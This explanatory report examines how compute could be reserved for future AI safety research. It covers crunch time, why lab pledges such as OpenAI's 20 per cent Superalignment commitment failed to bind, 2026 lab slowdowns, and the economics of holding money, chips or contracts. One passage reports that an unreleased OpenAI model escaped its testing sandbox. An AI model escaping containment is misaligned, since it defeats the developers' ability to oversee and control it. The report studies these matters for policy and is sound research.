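# Reserving Compute in Advance for Future AI Safety Research

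## What does it mean to reserve compute for future safety research?

A compute reserve is any asset or right set aside now so that AI safety research can use computing power later. The idea appeals to people who expect AI systems to do much of that research within a short, decisive period. They also expect the companies that control the chips to have strong reasons to use them for something else then. Much of the writing on the subject consists of proposals or analogies.

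### Compute and what it buys

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, defines compute as specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are usually rented by the GPU-hour, or one hour's use of one GPU. A cluster of 256 GPUs running around the clock supplies 6,144 GPU-hours a day, or about 2.2 million a year, and unused hours cannot be saved for later.

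Safety researchers need compute both to train AI models and to run them. In training, software feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or write code for a researcher. A big training run ties up thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, while inference splits more easily into separate jobs. Researchers train models to experiment on, and they increasingly use inference to have AI systems read papers, write code and run the experiments. For that second use, someone has to supply a good model as well as the chips.

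Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, can use the same chips for several purposes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists capability research (training stronger models and finding better methods), services for customers, and safety research. Safety research covers alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), and testing. A lab cannot sell the chip time it uses for safety research or put that time into its next model.

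Until recently, safety research funding mainly paid for people. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that more than 80 per cent of its grant money went to salaries. She said that in a few years most of it might go to renting GPU time or buying API credits, which are prepaid use of a lab's models over the internet. If a model can do a researcher's work, a funder could run more copies of it by renting more chips, and so buy in a day the labour that now takes years to recruit and train. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, calls the wider project "AI for AI safety" and considers automating alignment research an especially important part of it. Cotra says some version of the plan appears in the public safety statements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

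How much research a GPU-hour would produce is an open question. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is judgement, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. He thinks models cannot yet replace people at this and are unlikely to within 18 months. If he is right, compute would provide the part of the work that is already becoming easier to get. Cotra takes a milder view. She expects models to be good at safety research that resembles ordinary machine-learning engineering and worse at things like moral philosophy or policy design.

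### Crunch time

Crunch time is the short period before or during the arrival of dangerously capable AI, when some researchers expect safety work to matter most. Cotra imagines it starting when AI systems automate much of AI research, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next. She suggests a window of perhaps 12 months before things become uncontrollable, though she also mentions six months and two years. Her plan works only if the window lasts at least about six months and people can see it coming. If a model went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The plan would also fail if the first systems to automate AI research were useless for safety research.

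A forum post in the series *Slowing AI* collects the usual reasons why an hour of safety research would be worth more during crunch time than now. Models will be more powerful and so more helpful for the research. Researchers will know better what the dangerous systems look like. Labs will be able to pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one, because the system will exist. The post also notes that the field will be more crowded by then. It concludes that, roughly speaking, crunch time is more valuable than the time before it, but that the size of the difference is unclear, even for a particular goal. The post is about extra time, and applying its conclusion to extra compute requires the further assumption that compute will be what researchers are short of.

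Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss a stronger version of this argument, about philanthropic money, in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They consider the case for spending most of that money during the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid progress that automated AI research would set off. By then, investments in AI might have returned 10 to 100 times their value, and AI labour would remove the hiring bottleneck that keeps organisations from growing fast.

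According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N puts the figure at 30 to 50 per cent, partly because other future donors already hold AI shares too. A billion dollars might be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If it grows tenfold while everyone else's holdings do the same, it becomes ten billion in a pool of a trillion a year, or 1 per cent. Carol N also argues that organisations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust, and that money given later cannot make up for the lost time. A comment under the post quotes the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers late money nearly worthless because either the outcome is already lost, or things are going well and funding is abundant.

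These objections seem strong against saving everything but weaker against keeping a modest reserve. MacAskill favours some spending now, particularly spending that makes later giving more effective. But donors who wait may not be able to buy much compute at crunch time, even if they have plenty of money. Cotra points out that a lab with a large lead might refuse to sell access to its best models, and that even a willing seller might ask an enormous price, because the same chips could be training the lab's next system. This risk explains the interest in securing the compute itself, or a right to it, beforehand.

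### Why a promise may not hold

The simplest way to secure compute for future safety research would be for a lab to promise it. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips promises a fifth of them to safety research for the whole of next year, or about 175 million GPU-hours. (All figures in this example are invented.) Customers pay $2 for an hour of chip time, so keeping the promise will cost the lab $350 million in lost sales. The lab values the research at $300 million. It expects another $200 million of benefit from the promise itself, because good researchers will take jobs there and legislators will put less pressure on it. On the day of the announcement, the lab expects $500 million of value for $350 million, so it sincerely intends to keep its promise.

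Next year a rival is close behind, and the same chips would be worth $6 an hour if the lab used them on its next model. Keeping the promise would now cost the lab $1.05 billion. The researchers have already joined and the legislators have moved on to other issues, so the lab would gain only research worth $300 million, and it breaks the promise.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a plan is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The rival makes the temptation to abandon the plan much larger, but the lab would be tempted even without a rival, because at the old price of $2 it would still give up $350 million to get $300 million by keeping to the plan. The prospect of damage to its reputation might hold the lab to the plan, though in the bad year that damage would have to cost it about $750 million.

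A lab might have a good reason to break its promise to reserve compute. If the lab is careful and its rival is reckless, falling behind could itself be bad for safety, and a binding reserve would prevent the lab from using that compute to respond. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the lab's reason is good or merely convenient, and the lab has a strong incentive to believe its own excuse.

Cotra guesses that the labs' plans will most likely fail in a similar way. She thinks they will never make the big shift of AI labour from capabilities to safety, because competitors will be pressing them hard. A lab with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put 100 of them on safety. Wiblin, who interviewed her, notes that none of the companies has committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labour during crunch time. OpenAI did once pledge to safety 20 per cent of the compute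 it had secured by 2023, but The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports a former safety researcher's claim that the company had not kept the pledge.

Funders have a related problem. Wiblin imagined running a foundation at the first signs of crunch time and hesitating to commit billions, for fear that the alarm was false and nothing would be left for later. Cotra agreed, and added that grants at her foundation could need up to four layers of approval. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss value drift, the risk that a donor who saves for years ends up wanting different things.

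### Four features of a binding reserve

If time inconsistency is the problem, a reserve has to make breaking the promise impossible or less attractive when the promiser is later tempted to break it. This suggests four features to look for.

- A defined amount. "A fifth of our compute" leaves open which year's compute and which chips. A number of GPU-hours on a named class of chip, between two dates, leaves much less to argue over. The purpose is harder to pin down than the quantity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites earlier work showing that compute is detectable and quantifiable and that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but it adds that safety research is harder to tell from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can advance capability.
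- A holder other than the promiser. The lab in the example kept its chips, so breaking the promise took only a scheduling decision.
- A release rule. Somebody must have the authority to draw on the reserve, and the rule must name the event or decision, the trigger, that lets them. Without one the reserve could sit untouched through crunch time, or its managers could use it up on the first alarming news.
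- A cost for breach. The cost has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise in the year when the gain is largest. In the example a penalty of $60 million would have been enough at the old price and hopeless once the rival appeared.

Everyday arrangements have these features to different degrees. A promise to supply compute is backed by little except the lab's reputation. A budget line is an internal allocation that the executives who made it can reverse at the next planning round. A contract gives another party a legal claim to the compute, usually with damages if the lab fails to deliver it, although the lab may keep the chips in its possession. In escrow, a third party holds an asset and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. In a trust, a trustee owns the assets but must use them for named people or purposes.

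Of these arrangements, only escrow and trusts take the asset out of the promiser's control, which makes them attractive for reserving compute. Neither guarantees that the asset being held will turn into working compute.

### Does such a reserve exist?

As of October 2026, we have found no public example of a lab, funder or state placing compute, or rights to compute, in escrow for later safety work, though one could have done so under a private contract.

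The closest existing arrangement involving actual chips is a cluster of 256 GPUs, the size used for the arithmetic above, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers free to safety researchers. An outside body controls the chips and restricts them to approved projects on machine-learning safety. But the chips are meant to be used now, and CAIS holds none back for crunch time. The cluster also shows, on a small scale, what happens when everyone wants compute at once. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* warns that before conference deadlines researchers may find it difficult or impossible to reserve GPUs in advance, and that the scheduling software alone may then determine whose job runs.

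Anthropic has set aside shares, rather than compute, for public purposes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that in October 2026 the company committed 5 per cent of its stock to a fund for donations and for work on AI's effect on jobs. The commitment specifies an amount, but the shares will stay under Anthropic's control because a company it wholly owns will hold them. Anthropic has not yet published the fund's governance rules.

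Governments have not filled the gap. Six American companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four voluntary commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee to receive the reports. None of them sets aside compute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, comes somewhat closer. It proposes that governments define danger thresholds for automated AI research and give companies that cross them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer uses. This would create a trigger for moving resources but no reserve, since the resources would stay with the company until it crossed a threshold.

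Other proposals focus on buying chips or on who would hold the reserve. *Just Compute*, a forum post, sketches a nonprofit that would buy advanced chips and share them among academics and charities, partly out of worry that compute might not stay available. Its author later conceded that running a data centre would probably be too much overhead. MacAskill and Davidson discuss donors irrevocably handing their funds to independent foundations with binding constitutions, so that an outside party would hold the money. Cotra makes the most direct suggestion, which is that a funder could own GPUs, rent them to commercial users until crunch time, then redirect them to AI labour. The funder would not have to rely on a lab's promise to provide chips, but it would still need a deal with a lab to run the latest models on them. It would also have to decide when crunch time had come, perhaps with billions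 of dollars at stake.

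## Why did OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute not bind it?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling very capable AI systems. Ten months later it disbanded the team at the centre of that research, and people close to the team said it had never received anything near a fifth. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise. Both claims could be true, because the promise did not specify how much compute it covered, who would use it or when.

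### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI made the pledge when it launched its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute. This was an early version of the crunch-time plan, and it would need most of its compute late, once the automated researcher worked.

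The words "secured to date" limit the promise to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so anything it secured later doesn't count. The announcement gives no figure for that compute and leaves unclear whether "secured" meant only the chips already running or also capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later.

People soon described the pledge in ways that made its limit less clear. The South China Morning Post called it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which leaves out "to date" and could suggest a base that grows every year. Leike also shortened it in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023): "20% of compute is not a small amount".

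The pledge's purpose was also ambiguous. OpenAI introduced the team and the 20 per cent in one sentence, which made the compute sound like the team's own budget. But later in the announcement, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and other risks.

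### What the team received

Fortune's AI editor published the first detailed account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in May 2024. Days earlier, Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team. Half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team's work all told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

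According to these people, OpenAI never set the compute apart. The team got its chips through the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. If the account is right, the team had to compete with product and capability work for compute every quarter, as it would have without the pledge.

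One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, or 5 per cent a year for four years. It might also have meant 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever then stopped working with the team, which lost the only person with enough standing in the company to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the first account is right, the pledge depended on one executive's influence. A shortage from the beginning would suggest that OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge, and would also fit the problem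 of time inconsistency.

Leike supported his anonymous former colleagues under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His support matters because former colleagues from a disbanded team may well be bitter, and would naturally judge the company by the most generous reading of its promise. The team did some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

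According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. It is unclear from the summary whether this is a percentage of the 2023 compute or of the larger amount OpenAI was using by the time the team closed. Because an old chip does less work per hour than a new one, a lab could hand over a fifth of its chip-hours but much less than a fifth of its computing power.

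### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research (Senator Brian Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating.

In a letter to US lawmakers on 31 July, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). He described it as a commitment of at least 20 per cent of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured", and said the company had always intended it for safety work in general, not for one team. On this point, he gave no figure for the compute OpenAI had used so far.

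Altman repeated the claim the next day in a post that NDTV reproduces, saying OpenAI was committed to "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He didn't mention that the pledge was limited to compute OpenAI had already secured. Taken literally, his wording commits OpenAI to much more compute than the 2023 announcement did, for a much broader purpose.

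OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said from the start that many teams would work on it, so the Superalignment team's small share does not by itself prove a breach. But if OpenAI was using the pledged compute at an even pace, other teams must have been using a lot of it on the same problem, and Kwon offered no evidence that they were.

Kwon also changed the pledge's purpose to "AI safety", which includes testing current models for misuse, training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and much else that OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate from the new effort. If all this counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could meet the pledge partly with work it was already doing. This is more of a concern because, as Kahn reports, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced plans after Leike's resignation to put much more emphasis on testing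 models under development than on theoretical approaches to making more powerful future models safe.

Under a broad enough definition of safety compute, OpenAI could use up nearly the whole pledge on monitoring without doing any research. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that were true of everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 GPU-hours, or a sixth of the total. Monitoring may be well worth the money, but it is a running cost of using AI models, and it teaches researchers much less about aligning future models than experiments would.

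The announcement also set no yearly minimum. The pledge covers the four years to July 2027, so OpenAI could have provided very little compute so far and still meet the literal terms by providing the rest at the end. An outsider therefore can't show that OpenAI has broken those terms. It is easier to argue that OpenAI broke the spirit of the pledge, because it advertised the compute to recruit researchers, then refused their requests, apparently without telling them when the promised amount would arrive.

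### A fixed amount or a share of current compute

Even on the most generous reading, the pledge promises less than it seems to, because frontier labs keep adding chips. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI used 100 units of compute in the first year and that its total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The table compares two readings of the pledge with a promise of 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI has each year.

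| Year | Total compute | 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% of current compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20% of total) | 5 (5%) | 20 |
| 2 | 250 | 20 (8%) | 5 (2%) | 50 |
| 3 | 625 | 20 (3.2%) | 5 (0.8%) | 125 |
| 4 | 1,562.5 | 20 (1.3%) | 5 (0.3%) | 312.5 |
| All four | 2,537.5 | 80 (about 3%) | 20 (about 0.8%) | 507.5 (20%) |

On the generous reading, safety research gets about 3 per cent of the lab's compute over the four years, and on the "5 per cent a year" reading it gets a quarter of that. A share of current compute would provide more than six times as much as the generous reading, mostly in the last year.

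The third possibility Kahn's source mentioned was that most of the compute would be delivered at the end. Suppose the lab owes 20 units in all and delivers 1 unit in each of the first three years, then 17 in the fourth. Safety research would get 1 per cent of total compute in the first year, about 1.1 per cent in the fourth, and less in the years between. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 per cent would then be roughly on schedule. The wording of the 2023 announcement does not rule out this reading, though probably nobody who read it that year understood it that way.

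Late delivery would have suited OpenAI's research plan, since an automated researcher can't use compute before the researcher exists. But if it arrived in the fourth year, a reserve based on 2023 compute would, even on the generous reading, give it only 1.3 per cent of the lab's compute, leaving the rest for products and stronger models. The lab's growth also makes the literal pledge easier to keep as time passes. A lab growing at this rate could provide nothing for three years and then deliver all 80 units with about 5 per cent of its compute in the fourth.

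A promise of a share of current compute avoids this problem and so seems better suited to crunch time, but it is harder to enforce. The lab must give up more compute as it grows, so the temptation to break the promise is greatest when compute is most valuable. Outsiders would need to know the lab's total compute every year, including chips it rents from several suppliers. The lab and its critics would also have to agree on whether chips serving customers count towards the total. And while a lab can sign a contract now for a fixed amount, it can't hand over a share of next year's compute today because it doesn't yet know how much it will have.

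A lab could promise both a fixed minimum and a percentage of any compute above it. Stating the minimum as an amount of computation would make old chips count for less. This pledge would protect the reserve against both a bad year and rapid growth, but it would not change who controls the chips.

### How far the pledge was from a binding reserve

To be binding, a reserve needs a defined amount, someone other than the promiser to hold it, a rule for releasing it and a penalty for breaking the promise. OpenAI's pledge only partly defined the amount and had little of the other three.

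The pledge included a percentage, a base date and an end date, which is more than most promises about safety contain. But it didn't specify a number of GPU-hours, a class of chip or a schedule, and only OpenAI knew the size of the base. OpenAI also kept all the chips. The executives who decided how much compute the safety team got were also responsible for the company's other research, and they couldn't use the GPUs they gave to the team for that research.

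The pledge also had no rule for when OpenAI must release the compute. The team could request it, but no date or event entitled them to receive it. OpenAI could have replied that it was saving the compute for an automated researcher that would make better use of it later, which would have been a respectable reason under its own plan. According to Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team whether OpenAI had a schedule for saving compute in this way.

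Breaking the promise did hurt OpenAI. The company lost Sutskever and Leike, and Kahn counts at least six other safety researchers who had left in the preceding months, though not all of them over compute. It also got bad press and a letter from the Senate. But a loss of reputation only deters a company if people find out, and the former employees best placed to reveal that the compute had not arrived risked losing a lot of money by doing so. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and was changing its paperwork.

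The executives' control of the compute looks like a more serious weakness than the pledge's inexact amount. A more exact amount would have shortened the later argument by letting the team show what it was owed, but the same executives could still have refused to provide the chips.

### What labs did voluntarily in 2026

In 2026 two frontier labs moved resources towards safety while competing fiercely with each other, although neither had a binding reserve. These cases are evidence against the view that labs under pressure will always choose capability research.

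OpenAI went first, announcing in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that this included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it intended to release, while the company secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company acted after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and that it also shifted resources towards safety, which could mean staff, chips or both.

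In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced several steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and called them voluntary and unilateral. The company delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also began a trial 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capability research, and it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

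Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. If both statements are true, Anthropic gave up some of its competitive position as a precaution. Moving staff may matter even more than moving chips if Africa is right that judgement is the main bottleneck in alignment research.

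It is harder to say how much compute for safety research this produced. Delaying a training run frees the chips it would have used, but the lab could use them to serve customers or run smaller capability experiments. Much of the work Anthropic described was security, such as protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, which protects the company's most valuable property as well as the public. Both labs seem to have done what their leaders wanted to do at the time, whereas a compute reserve is meant to provide compute for safety research even when leaders would rather not.

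Outsiders can't easily check the moves either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the reported delay more credible, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to maintain it.

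The main limitation of discretionary moves is that the executives who order them can cancel them without breaking a contract or persuading a trustee. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but it could also become satisfied quickly if a rival pulled ahead. Its judgement had already changed once that year. According to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, when OpenAI did, and three months later it was postponing a training run. That change favoured safety, but Anthropic could use the same discretion to put safety second.

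Anthropic has loosened a voluntary commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. It also said its current policy defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level, although that policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic was able to make the promise, revise it and judge the revision acceptable itself, though a company may have good reasons to revise a policy written for much weaker models.

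More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks the labs are doing useful things here but have not given full access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. They already had that property when they made the promise, so if he is right, they narrowed it more because of the drawbacks of carrying it out than because they learned something new.

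Altman has defended this sort of flexibility. In a New Yorker passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he says some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but his field changes extremely quickly. The arithmetic above gives him some support. A reserve fixed in 2023 would have become a tiny part of a growing lab's compute by 2027, and a chief executive who wanted to could move far more compute to safety in an afternoon. But researchers can't plan around that possibility. A team that expects a large block of compute at crunch time has to decide years earlier whom to hire and which experiments to prepare, without knowing whether the compute will ever arrive.

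Leaders at both labs have asked for rules that would bind them. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Amodei wants legislation partly because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. His argument is mainly about rivals who won't join in, but a law could also hold a company to its own earlier intentions, unless the company managed to weaken the law once complying became expensive.

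## If compute cannot be stored, what can be held in its place?

An hour of chip time that nobody uses is lost. If a GPU sits idle for a year, its owner still has only 8,760 hours to use the next year, on an older chip. A compute reserve therefore has to hold something its managers can turn into compute later, such as money, shares, chips, a contract for future capacity, or a financial contract on the price of compute.

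### Why compute is unlike oil or gold

People can store oil and gold, which helps keep their future prices in line with today's. If oil for delivery next year costs much more than oil today, traders can buy oil now, store it and sell it next year, which pulls the two prices together. Nobody can store GPU-hours. *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a Chinese news report by 杨, mentions recent research which found that the usual pricing rules for commodity futures do not carry over to compute for this reason.

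Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, compares compute to both oil and electricity in Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. Electricity seems the closer match, because suppliers must generate most of it as people use it. Compute is likewise limited on any day to the chips running that day. If demand jumped at crunch time, nobody could release a stockpile to meet it, and buyers would face higher prices, queues or both.

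The nearest thing to storing compute is to use it now and keep the results, such as a trained model or experimental data. But this leaves no compute for experiments that researchers will only think of later.

### Five holdings and four risks

A reserve faces four risks. Compute could become too expensive. It could become physically unavailable, so that nobody will sell it at a price the reserve can pay. The reserve's assets could become obsolete. Finally, the people in control could decide to use the assets for something else. The table shows how far each holding protects against each risk.

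| Holding | High price | Physical shortage | Obsolescence | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Only if investment returns and better chips outpace it | No | Yes, because it can buy the newest chips | No |
| Shares in AI or chip companies | Partly, if they rise along with demand for compute | No | Mostly | No |
| Chips | Yes | Yes, given power and a data centre | No | Partly: a lab can't take them back, but their owner can sell them |
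| Contract for future capacity | Yes, if it fixes the price | Mostly, if the supplier delivers | Depends on which chip it names | Partly: the supplier owes something for breach, but the holder may resell |
| Future or option on the price | Yes, until it expires | No | No, if it tracks an old chip | No |

None of the five kinds of reserve protects well against the promiser changing its mind, so any reserve still needs to be held by someone else.

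### What money would buy

Money is the easiest thing to hold, and its worth to a reserve depends on how much compute it will eventually buy. For money held for T years:

compute bought = (M/p) × ((1 + r)(1 + g))^T / s

Here M is the sum set aside, p is today's price for a unit of compute, r is the yearly return on the investment, and g is the yearly gain in compute per dollar. The scarcity multiplier, s, is the price of compute at crunch time divided by what it would have been on the normal trend.

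Today the money would buy M/p units of compute. After T years the money has grown by a factor of (1 + r)^T, and better chips have multiplied the amount of compute each dollar buys by (1 + g)^T. Scarcity then divides the result by s.

Suppose, for illustration, that a funder sets aside $1 million when compute costs $2 per GPU-hour, enough to buy 500,000 GPU-hours. The money earns 10 per cent a year and compute per dollar improves by 40 per cent a year, so the amount of compute the money can buy grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.4, or 1.54, each year. After three years it can buy 3.65 times as much, equivalent to 1.83 million of today's GPU-hours, if compute sells at its trend price (s = 1). At twice the trend price (s = 2) it buys about 913,000, and at ten times the trend price (s = 10) about 183,000. If s exceeds 3.65, the money buys less than it would have today.

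The break-even value of s is therefore ((1 + r)(1 + g))^T, and it is sensitive to all three inputs.

| Return (r) | Gain in compute per dollar (g) | Years (T) | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 3 | 3.65 |
| 5% | 40% | 3 | 3.18 |
| 10% | 0% | 3 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 40% | 1 | 1.54 |
| 10% | 40% | 5 | 8.66 |

The gain in compute per dollar matters much more here than the investment return. If crunch time comes in a year, compute only has to cost 54 per cent more than its trend price for the funder to lose by waiting. A reserve held in money therefore does worst if crunch time comes early and sharply, which is also when other preparations are least likely to be ready.

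### Real prices beside the illustrative ones

Ten per cent is a fairly optimistic return for a fund that wants to avoid large losses. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) gives a yield of 4.93 per cent on ten-year US government bonds in late November 2026, close to the return in the second row of the table.

Nobody has observed crunch time, so no one can measure s for it, but the rental market of 2026 gives some idea of how fast compute can become scarce. Rents seem to have fallen in 2025. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, which appears to date from early 2026, Li recalled people saying the year before that the price of compute would "keep going down forever". The investor Tunguz reports that the rent for a B200, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, then rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, a factor of 2.14. On the illustrative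 inputs, after a jump of that size, money saved for three years would still buy 1.7 times as much compute as at the start, while money saved for one year would buy less than at the start.

Tunguz also notes that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 rental prices. This is only a correlation, and labs release models often. But if better models increase demand for chips, rental prices should rise fastest around the time a safety reserve would start buying.

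Between January and October, rents rose 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200 and 35 per cent for its H100, both from the older Hopper generation, and 120 per cent for the B200. These figures come from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm a16z, which used data from the pricing company Ornn. H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23 per cent below their January level in the first quarter before recovering, according to a Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The same report gives different rises for the year (143, 111 and 54 per cent), but these may combine two different measures, since Asianet Newsable says rents exceeded a standard depreciation path by 9 to 143 per cent.

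Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that a16z's crypto arm led a funding round for Ornn, so both firms gain if investors come to see compute as a valuable asset. But The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that prices from another start-up, Liquid Compute, also rose, from $4.55 an hour for the newer B300 chip in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026.

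Rent for the B300 then fell to $7.19 in November. Liquid Compute's chief executive put this down to new US export rules, which left Asian data centres with chips they had meant to rent to Chinese customers. Waters reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents by as much as 35 per cent in the same month. In early December, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relayed reports that some AI companies regretted renting so much compute and were reselling it, and that prices for multi-year contracts had dropped sharply. It also cited TechCrunch as saying that the main price indexes had stayed fairly stable. So rents have risen a lot since late 2025 and have recently begun to slip, though it is unclear how far.

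In November 2025, $1 million would have rented about 220,000 B300 hours. A year later, with 5 per cent interest, it would have grown to $1.05 million but rented only about 146,000 hours, a third fewer. A funder who had waited through 2025, when rents were falling, would have been able to rent more hours.

Estimating g is harder, because sellers quote prices per chip-hour and chips differ in how much work they do in an hour. In Tunguz's figures, a B200 cost 28 cents an hour more than an H200 in early March and $1.80 more six weeks later. If a B200 does twice the work of an H200 (an invented ratio), switching to the newer chip gave a buyer about 76 per cent more compute per dollar in March but only 27 per cent more in April. The chips were the same, so their owners were keeping more of the benefit. A forecast of g based on engineering progress could therefore be right about chip performance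 and still overestimate how much compute a reserve's money will buy.

Buying finished AI work might give a better rate. Labs charge for the use of their models by the token, a small chunk of text. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions in 2026, and Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that token costs fell while GPU rents rose by 20 to 70 per cent over the past year. If the reserve is meant for AI systems that read papers and write code, tokens may be the more relevant unit. But tokens can only be bought while a lab is willing to sell access to a good model, and Cotra worries that a leading lab might stop.

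### Shares in AI and chip companies

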